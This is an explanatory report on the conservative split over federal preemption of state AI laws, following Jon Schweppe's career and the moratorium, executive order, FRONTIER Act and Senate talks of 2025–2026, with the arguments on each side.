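# Jon Schweppe and the conservative dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

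## Who Jon Schweppe is and what Congress and the White House proposed

Jon Schweppe is a senior advisor at the American Principles Project, a socially conservative advocacy group, and he opposes federal laws that would stop U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence. Most of his opponents in that dispute are also on the political right, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Starting in May 2025, Republicans, later joined by some Democrats, tried several ways to override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted an override by early December 2026.

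### Schweppe's career

Schweppe worked on political campaigns, mainly in communications and policy, before he joined the group in 2014, according to the biography that the American Principles Project publishes. ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*, a page drawn from the ethics disclosure he filed on entering government, dates his time as the group's policy director from December 2014 to March 2025. (The similarly named Center for American Principles is a different organisation, and it signed a letter in favour of overriding state AI laws.)

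Much of his work in that decade concerned the large technology companies, and *Washingtonian* magazine put him on its list of influential policy people for it in 2022 and 2023. The American Conservative's author page *Jon Schweppe* (2022) illustrates his views. In "Time to Trust Bust Big Tech", from November 2021, he recommended that conservatives use antitrust legislation against corporate power. In February 2023 he and Craig Parshall wrote about Google and Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. His outlook is that of the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and favour using government to restrain them. The opposing camp is the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want few rules on AI development.

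On 9 March 2025, Schweppe announced on social media that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had hired him as a senior policy advisor. *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (MLex, 2025) reported the hire three days later. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and antitrust law. Weingarten (2026), in *People — 'Project 2025' contributor steps away from FTC*, reported his departure on 10 February 2026. In *Fund the FTC*, a post on his newsletter Populist Solutions, Schweppe wrote that he returned to the American Principles Project that month.

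The best-known defeat of a federal override of state AI laws came in July 2025, when Schweppe worked for a Trump appointee and the clause was part of Trump's own budget bill. In that job, he could argue internally but could hardly run an outside pressure campaign, so the vote is poor evidence of his personal influence, whatever his group and its allies contributed. He was still at the FTC when Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, and he wasn't free to campaign as an advocate again until February 2026.

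One of the group's first campaigns after his return was for a larger FTC budget. In a letter on 13 March 2026, the American Principles Project and people from seven other centre-right organisations asked congressional appropriators to give the agency $575 million for fiscal year 2027. Trump had requested $427 million, and a House subcommittee later chose $384 million. The signatories conceded that conservatives rarely ask for larger agency budgets but argued that the FTC is worth the money, citing its $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon. Schweppe reprinted and endorsed the letter, so his opposition to overriding state AI laws does not come from a general dislike of federal regulators.

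### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which places valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from legislating on some matter. Even without such a statute, courts will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, for instance because nobody could obey both, which is called conflict preemption.

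An express preemption clause can leave states a lot of room to regulate or very little. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, and a ceiling is a standard that they may not. If Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within fifteen days, as one 2026 draft would have done, a state could keep a three-day deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their laws and need not replace them with a federal rule. Most proposals also contain carve-outs, which leave certain categories of state law, such as child safety, in force.

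Federal preemption could have affected many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption call these state laws a patchwork.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

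The House of Representatives passed the first proposal in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget package. For ten years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as rules on AI in hiring. The exceptions were chiefly for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House offered no federal safety standard in exchange.

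The clause had to change form in the Senate because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. Senate rules limit such a bill to provisions with a real effect on spending or revenue. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to money from BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), the roughly $42 billion federal programme for extending broadband. To receive new BEAD funds, states would have had to suspend enforcement of their AI laws. They could have refused, but a rural state still waiting for its networks would have given up money to build them.

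Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a last-minute compromise that would have cut the term to five years, but it fell apart. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was narrower than that count suggests, because the clause had no chance of surviving once the compromise failed, and senators who wanted preemption, including Cruz, also voted to remove it.

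### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. They wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which attracts unrelated clauses because Congress passes it nearly every year. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promoted the idea, and Trump publicly endorsed it. The proposal lacked the votes to pass, and in early December House leaders went ahead with the defence bill without it.

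Trump then acted on his own authority, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the grant money that states do not need for building networks. Trump instructed his advisers, including Sacks, to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The order also directed the FTC, Schweppe's employer, to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

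None of this voids a state law. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but a state law stands until Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down. The task force has to win its cases one law at a time, on existing grounds such as a claim that a state is burdening interstate commerce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since the order, goes further and takes the position stated in the title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That position is right about the order but too broad as a general rule, since a federal agency can preempt state law by regulation where Congress has given it the power to do so. The BEAD condition relies on funding instead of lawsuits, so a state can keep its statute if it forgoes the funds.

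### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would have kept their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, but lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. The recommendations contained no statutory text, so a member of Congress would have to turn them into a bill before they could affect any state law.

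Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced the most detailed attempt, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while leaving laws on the use or deployment of models in force. Trahan's office said the draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of its SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover the most capable models, as "federalized", but the draft gave that word no meaning distinct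 from preemption.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state laws it displaced with federal requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, undergo an outside audit twice a year and report critical incidents within fifteen days, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, an industry trade group, supported the effort in general but called the auditing regime aggressive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from business, civil society and labour groups.

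According to Capitol Releases, Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the part of the draft on frontier models and narrowed its preemption clause. These changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June version. They introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

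Its preemption clause, Section 9, bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Despite the word "new," the clause also reaches laws already on the books, since it covers enforcement as well as adoption, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets.

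The bill's exceptions are wide. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, and they could set rules for their own governments' use of AI. They could also regulate people and companies that use or deploy AI, provided they put no obligations on developers about how models are built, tested or released. The bill does not attach that condition to laws protecting minors, so a state could legislate on sexually explicit content, self-harm, age verification or parental controls even where the burden fell on a developer. This is a large concession to social conservatives, for whom child safety is a central concern.

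The July text also has a gap. Its federal duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. Section 9, however, defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. The text would therefore override a state rule requiring a smaller company to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk, without imposing a federal duty in its place.

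On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the bill with a larger change. It converts Section 9 to what she calls "floor preemption", which would let state laws more protective than the federal bill survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If the final wording matches the summary, the bill will no longer give supporters of preemption the main thing they have wanted since 2025, relief for companies from stricter state rules.

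### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

In the Senate, Blackburn published a draft in March 2026 that combined a single federal rulebook with new duties to protect children. By September, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the main negotiation. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. As of mid-September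 the negotiators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the bill would override.

State legislatures kept working on AI laws in the meantime. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it although CCIA had asked him to veto it. At a Washington conference on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said he would bring back a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia also attacked a three-year preemption provision in the frontier bill, telling the audience, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The three-year term comes from the June draft, and Section 9 as introduced in July has no expiry date. Either Fiefia had the older version in mind or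 the unreleased revision restores the limit.

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), and they would probably find a federal floor easier to accept than a ceiling. A bill setting a floor would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and a floor that allows stricter state laws is not the minimally burdensome standard he asked for in March.

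## The case for a single federal rulebook: Cruz, Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz

A federal floor would leave companies subject to whichever state has the strictest rules, a situation Cruz, Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz want to end. Cruz worries mostly about losing a race to China, Sacks about who has jurisdiction over a product that crosses state lines, and the venture firm about costs for the kind of start-ups it funds.

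### Cruz on China and Europe

Cruz expects the country that leads in AI to spread its values through it. If China wins, he told audiences at summits held by Axios and Politico, AI will be used for surveillance and control around the world. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* reproduces his remarks. On that view, a state law that slows an American developer harms the whole country, but the legislators who passed it answer only to their own state's voters. That is a good reason to let Congress decide, since it answers to everyone affected.

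Cruz cites the early internet as evidence that light regulation works. President Clinton kept federal rules light in the 1990s, while Europe, in Cruz's account, required approval in advance. Cruz says that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger, and he attributes the difference to technology and shale energy. The gap shrinks considerably after adjusting for price levels, and shale has nothing to do with internet rules. The comparison also concerns how heavy regulation is rather than which level of government writes it, and a national rulebook can be as heavy as any state's.

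Cruz wants lighter federal rules too. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask federal regulators to waive or modify existing rules so they can test new AI products. The bill covers only federal rules, so he needs a separate law to override state rules. He accepts federal regulation of particular harms. He and Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, when a victim notifies them. He has also proposed banning social media accounts for children under 13.

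By September 2026, Cruz had moved somewhat away from light-touch regulation. Stan reports that Cruz described the Senate talks, in a post on X, as work on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The draft includes a power to block unsafe models, which is close to the advance approval he had blamed for Europe's decline.

### Sacks and the "One Rulebook" post

On 8 December 2025, three days before Trump signed the order, Sacks answered Republican critics such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida in his "One Rulebook" post on X. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it everywhere over the internet. Sacks called this "clearly interstate commerce", according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship. He argued that the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate such commerce.

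He also rejected the words "moratorium" and "amnesty", saying he wanted a common federal standard. His defence depends on what Congress enacts. Neither the House moratorium nor the December order supplied a federal rule to replace the state laws it targeted, but the Obernolte-Trahan bill fits his description much better.

In a part of the post aimed at conservatives, Sacks wrote that Republican states may want to stop AI companies from discriminating against conservatives, but California's rules will count for more because it has more market power and closer ties to the industry. He cited efforts in California, Colorado and Illinois to penalise "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that disadvantage a protected group. He blamed the same kind of meddling for the pictures of a black George Washington that Google's Gemini once produced. A federal law would take that power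 from California but give it to whoever controls the federal government, and Democrats are about to control Congress.

Congress plainly has the authority Sacks describes. Farlow finds it clear in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, would have allowed the 2025 moratorium. Sacks's post therefore makes a reasonable case for a statute but a much weaker one for the lawsuits Trump authorised three days later.

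Sacks's influence was at its peak that week. The order gave his post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a role in all six of its operative sections, including choosing which state laws to challenge and drafting the bill. He defended it on television the next day as the White House's "AI czar", and Insurance Journal reports that he singled out Colorado's discrimination law as "probably the most excessive". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still called him a Trump AI adviser in April. But The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, directed the agencies working on AI for eight months of 2026, which suggests that Sacks had less control over the policy than in December.

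### Andreessen Horowitz and the cost to start-ups

The firm's case is older than the preemption fight. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) accuse large companies of using regulation to keep start-ups, which they call "Little Tech", out of the market. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two of the firm's staff, applied this argument to state AI laws after the moratorium failed. They argue that a large company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb the cost of audits, safety protocols and disclosures, but a start-up without a general counsel must take the money and staff from its product. They add that each additional state with its own requirements raises the cost.

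According to a study they cite, profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones after Europe's privacy law took effect. The result shows that burdensome rules hurt small companies more, but not that a single rulebook would protect them. Europe's privacy law is a single law for the whole EU, and a strict federal law could have the same effect.

New York's RAISE Act applies only when training a model costs more than a set amount, which leaves out most start-ups. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that legislators have already amended it to cover distillation, the practice of using one model to train another. Their complaint is stronger against Colorado's law, which also puts duties on businesses that merely use AI systems.

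### The interstate-commerce argument and its critics

Andreessen Horowitz goes further than Sacks on the Constitution. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that some state AI laws may be invalid even if Congress never acts. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that Congress's power over interstate commerce implicitly limits what states may do. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court can strike down a law that treats local and outside companies alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

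The main obstacle for them is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The majority stressed that pork producers could change all their operations, set aside some of them for California, or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy answer that AI developers lack those options. A developer in Washington State who never does business in New York could come under the RAISE Act because another company built a New York service on their model. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, can't keep them out of any state. A developer also can't write a safety disclosure that covers only one state's risks. As for benefits, they say that the RAISE Act and a similar California bill, AB 1018, require costly procedures without directly protecting anyone from harmful uses of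 AI. Perault and Ramaswamy would leave states free to punish those uses, such as fraud and discrimination.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, disagrees. Its commentary on a leaked draft of the December order, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), calls the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft mentions. Bullock reads *Ross* to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses, and Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few AI bills do. *Pike* was about an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes, which the Court distinguished from safety legislation, where states have long had more room to regulate. In Bullock's view, whether the RAISE Act makes New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment for their legislature. He accepts that a law exempting in-state developers would probably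 fail and that the federal task force might win a case.

Bullock has the better argument about safety laws. *Ross* didn't abolish the *Pike* test, which six justices wanted to keep, and the lack of an exit is a real difference between AI and pork. But a challenger still has to show that a law's costs clearly exceed its benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) admit that judges almost never have the data to compare the two. They propose ways to produce it, including federal reviews of state laws and cost estimates attached to state bills. Until that data exists, a court has little basis for overruling a legislature.

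Colorado's law provided an early test. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the interstate-commerce argument among the company's claims. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April but relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, alleging that the law pushes companies to discriminate by race and sex. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint doesn't mention effects on other states. The complaint thus omits the interstate-commerce argument, which Trump's order had listed first.

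### Free-market conservatives

Support for preemption extends well beyond the technology industry. On 28 January 2026 Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, sent Congress a letter from 43 organisations asking it to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws. The signatories included Grover Norquist for Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and eleven state-level think tanks, such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan. Some signatories do represent the industry, including NetChoice, CCIA and Build American AI, an advocacy group connected to Leading the Future.

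Conservatives usually defend the powers of the states, but Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that if Congress does nothing, a few states will set the rules for everyone else, and people elsewhere will have no vote on them. It asks for a pause while Congress writes a lasting framework, with existing laws and federal agencies still in place. But it doesn't say how long the pause should last or name any state law it should cover. Without an end date, the pause could become permanent if Congress failed to agree on a framework.

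The signatories also say that companies will pass compliance costs on to consumers, but Perault and Ramaswamy claim that AI companies often can't because so many people use free versions. Both could be true in different parts of the market, but they lead to different legal conclusions, since in *Ross*, the ability to pass on costs counted against the pork producers.

### Lobbying and election spending

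Andreessen Horowitz has backed its arguments with lobbying and political donations. Insurance Journal describes the December order as the result of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI, Google and the venture firm. The firm had already helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the group launched in August 2025 with a combined $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI figures and others. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor, and OpenAI is valued at close to $1 trillion, so the group represents more than Little Tech.

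Public First, a rival network whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports tighter regulation. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to groups on both sides by late September 2026.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his Democratic congressional primary in June.

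Leading the Future then held back. It had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the AI groups had noticed how unpopular the technology had become. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman, who had given $25 million, had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the same again. The money may have helped defeat Bores, but it hadn't produced a preemption statute.

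### Two state laws under three proposals

Two hypothetical laws make the proposals easier to compare. The first would require companies that offer companion chatbots to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors. The second, similar to California's SB 53, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The House version of the 2025 moratorium would probably have stopped any state from enforcing either law, because both single out AI. In the Senate version, only states that took a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to comply. Cruz's committee said those states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, including ones on child safety online (Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). A rule on age checks for all websites would have passed that test, but a rule only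 for chatbots probably would not have, even if it served the same purpose.

The December 2025 order does not void either law. The transparency law is more likely to be challenged in court, because the order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, although Bullock doubts the commission has the authority to adopt one.

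The order protects the chatbot law less than it seems to. Section 8(b) of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) exempts child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but only from the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft. The sections on lawsuits and federal funding have no such exemption, so the Justice Department could sue over a child-safety law and the Commerce Department could list it as "onerous". Either step would be politically awkward, since Trump says in the order that a national framework should protect children.

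If enacted, the March 2026 framework would have preempted the transparency law, because that law regulates how companies develop models. The chatbot law would have had a good chance of surviving, since the framework left child protection to the states. However, the framework's examples were general laws, so a company could have argued that the exception did not cover a statute written only for AI chatbots.

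## Schweppe's objections and his public exchanges with supporters of preemption

### What Schweppe has said about AI

Research for this report found only one public statement by Schweppe on AI. In April 2026, about two months after he left the FTC, he endorsed Cruz's CHATBOT Act on behalf of the American Principles Project. The statement concerns children and chatbots and doesn't mention preemption or state laws, so nothing found in his own words confirms that he opposes preemption.

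Schweppe briefly argues for the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026). He cites "horrific chatbot stories in the news" and what victims and their families have told his group. He concludes that Congress must give parents more control over what their children do online, and that this bill would do so. He appeals to child protection and parental authority, but not to states' rights, distrust of large technology companies, Republican electoral interest or the absence of a federal replacement for state laws. He also gives no reason why Congress should act instead of the states, and his premises would equally support a state chatbot law.

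Cruz wrote the bill with Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii. According to its supporters, companies would need a parent's consent before a child could open a chatbot account, and protective settings would be on by default. The bill would also limit the time children spend with a chatbot and what it remembers about them. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it, so states would help enforce rules they had no say in writing. None of the 15 endorsements that the committee published addresses whether the bill would override stricter state laws.

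Backing the bill therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view on preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it too, and in June he attacked the Obernolte-Trahan draft for turning a minimum standard into a maximum. Schweppe could likewise support the bill and oppose the draft.

His group has also asked for federal rules on chatbots. On 30 April 2026 it praised the Senate Judiciary Committee for advancing the GUARD Act, a bill led by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to American Principles Project's *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026), the bill would require chatbots to verify users' ages and would ban minors from AI companions that simulate emotional relationships. The ban is stricter than the consent rule in Cruz's bill because parents could not waive it. The group's president, Terry Schilling,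 said child safety should guide technology "rather than unchecked interests of Silicon Valley". Schweppe's own statement doesn't express this distrust of big companies. Schilling didn't mention preemption either.

Schweppe's other published work adds little on preemption. The American Conservative lists seven articles by him from October 2020 to June 2026, and none has AI in its title. The most recent defends Trump's tariffs. He also writes a newsletter and posts on X, where he may have said more. His job at the FTC could explain silence during the 2025 fights, but not after February 2026.

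It is therefore unknown whether Schweppe would accept preemption in return for a strong federal standard, or whether his view has changed. He accepts federal regulation of technology, since he has asked for a chatbot law and a larger FTC budget. But those requests are consistent with wanting federal rules to be either a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they cannot.

### Exchanges with Cruz, Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz

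The April endorsement is Schweppe's only documented exchange with Cruz, Sacks or Andreessen Horowitz. In it he wrote that Cruz "has long been a champion on this issue", meaning children's safety online. Cruz's committee published the praise, but no reply from Cruz has been found.

If Schweppe clashed with Sacks earlier, it was most likely during the fight over the December 2025 order. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that populist conservatives unsuccessfully pitched two alternative drafts to the White House that week, but does not name the drafters. Schweppe still worked for the FTC at the time, and nothing connects him to either draft.

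Schweppe's stated position on child safety is close to those of Cruz and Sacks. Cruz wants federal chatbot rules and has defended the moratorium, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation in June 2025 that China would gain "the dominant economic position for the next generation" if America lost the AI race. Sacks sorts the administration's aims into "5 Cs", with child safety first, ahead of communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Their shared priority does not settle what should happen to state chatbot laws if Congress passes a weak law or none.

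The distance from Andreessen Horowitz looks greater, at least for Schweppe's group. Schilling wants Congress to restrain Silicon Valley, while the venture firm finances candidates who favour lighter regulation. In the first quarter of 2026, the firm and its two founders supplied all $25 million that the super PAC Leading the Future raised, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Their positions still overlap more than this suggests, because the firm's staff would let states punish harmful uses of AI. An age check is harder to classify because it applies before any harm has occurred and puts a compliance cost on the company.

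### Would Congress replace the rules it removed?

Schweppe has taken no documented position on the three questions that most sharply divide supporters and opponents of preemption, including whether Congress would write adequate rules once it had preempted state laws.

Opponents had good reason to doubt the 2025 moratorium, since the House offered no federal safety standard in exchange. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) still called for displacing state laws before agreeing on a replacement. If work on the replacement then stalled, companies would already have the relief they wanted and less reason to accept new duties.

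Children's safety bills show how easily work in Congress can stall. *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), examines the idea of packaging such bills with preemption and describes a large gap between the House and Senate versions of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate wanted to place a duty of care on platforms, but the House preferred parental controls. Thune warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, saw little room in the calendar. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills.

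Supporters of preemption can answer that the moratorium is no longer the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours a national framework, argued in March 2026 that the moratorium fight had produced a consensus against preempting state laws without such a framework. Its *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) concedes that this left the framework's scope and substance open. The January letter shows that the consensus was incomplete, but the main House bill followed it. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described the June draft as combining preemption with a plan to write existing federal AI programmes into law. The draft also put new duties on large developers.

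The need for votes from both parties makes an empty replacement less likely too. Jung (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Congress can't preempt state AI laws without a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. A repeat of the 2025 moratorium now looks unlikely. A more realistic worry is that a bill will replace state laws with federal rules that cover less, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does for smaller developers.

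### Do carve-outs protect enough?

Even a generous carve-out helps only if legislators can tell which laws it covers. Many proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning roughly those that don't single out AI. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means and concludes that it is often uncertain which laws a given proposal would leave in place.

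A state could defend Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation, as a general law, while an AI company could argue that its real target was AI. Tennessee legislators passed the act in response to AI, but they did it by extending an existing right over a person's name and likeness. Blackburn told colleagues that the moratorium would undermine the act, along with a new child safety law in Texas, Cruz's state.

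Congress could instead list subjects exempt from preemption. The failed compromise between Cruz and Blackburn exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers, as well as laws against identity theft. In Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), J.B. Branch, who works on technology for that consumer advocacy group, said the new language "fixes nothing" because Congress would still be overriding the states. That goes too far, since a clear exemption for child safety would save some laws that the original clause would have suspended. But the objection is fair from someone who also wants states to regulate discrimination or catastrophic risk.

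A single bill can also combine child-safety rules with other AI regulation. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that White House intervention derailed an AI bill in Utah. Republican state lawmakers who protested said that officials were pressing states to abandon legislation on risks at leading AI labs and on the safety of young people. A carve-out for children might save only the child-safety provisions of a law that covers both. It also wouldn't prevent political pressure, which can stop a bill before any court has to interpret an exemption.

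The best answer to these doubts is to write the exemption more precisely, as the FRONTIER Act does for laws protecting minors. If the main concern is child safety, as it is in Schweppe's one statement, that clause addresses most of it. It would not satisfy someone who thinks states should also be free to set stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

### Do state laws burden small firms?

When Cruz collected endorsements for the moratorium, Americans for Prosperity warned that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. This is plausible, because a company with ten employees has to find out which states' laws apply to it and spend time on every difference between them. But Andreessen Horowitz's own staff admit that good data on the size of the burden is scarce.

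The burden also depends on which laws Congress removes. Displacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act would do little today for most start-ups, which those laws don't cover. The FRONTIER Act would mainly protect smaller developers from similar rules that states might adopt later. It would still let states write different rules on age checks and parental consent, which could directly affect a small chatbot company. The carve-out most attractive to social conservatives therefore keeps the differing state rules that such a company is most likely to face.

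This gives supporters of preemption their best reply to anyone who shares Schweppe's concern for children. One strict national rule on chatbots could protect children in every state, including those without their own chatbot laws, and a small company would have to build only one system to comply. The reply works only if the national rule is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. The CHATBOT Act's consent requirement would be less strict than a state's outright ban on AI companions for minors.

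## Schweppe's allies among state officials and populist conservatives

Conservatives opposed preemption for several reasons, some of which leave more room for a deal with Congress than others. Most of these opponents are allies of Schweppe's group only in that they took the same side, but a few family-policy organisations formally joined a coalition with it in 2026.

### Governors, attorneys general and state legislators

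Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the 2025 moratorium, and 16 other governors signed her letter. In the letter, which Woolf quotes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the Republican governors supported Trump's budget bill and his goal of American dominance in AI, but objected to a clause that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Taken literally, that objection applies even to a good federal law, since the states would still lose those powers.

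Sanders objected again in November 2025, when Republican leaders wanted to put preemption in the defence bill. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also objected, calling the plan "an insult to voters" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Sanders, DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri accused Trump of abandoning his own voters for large technology companies.

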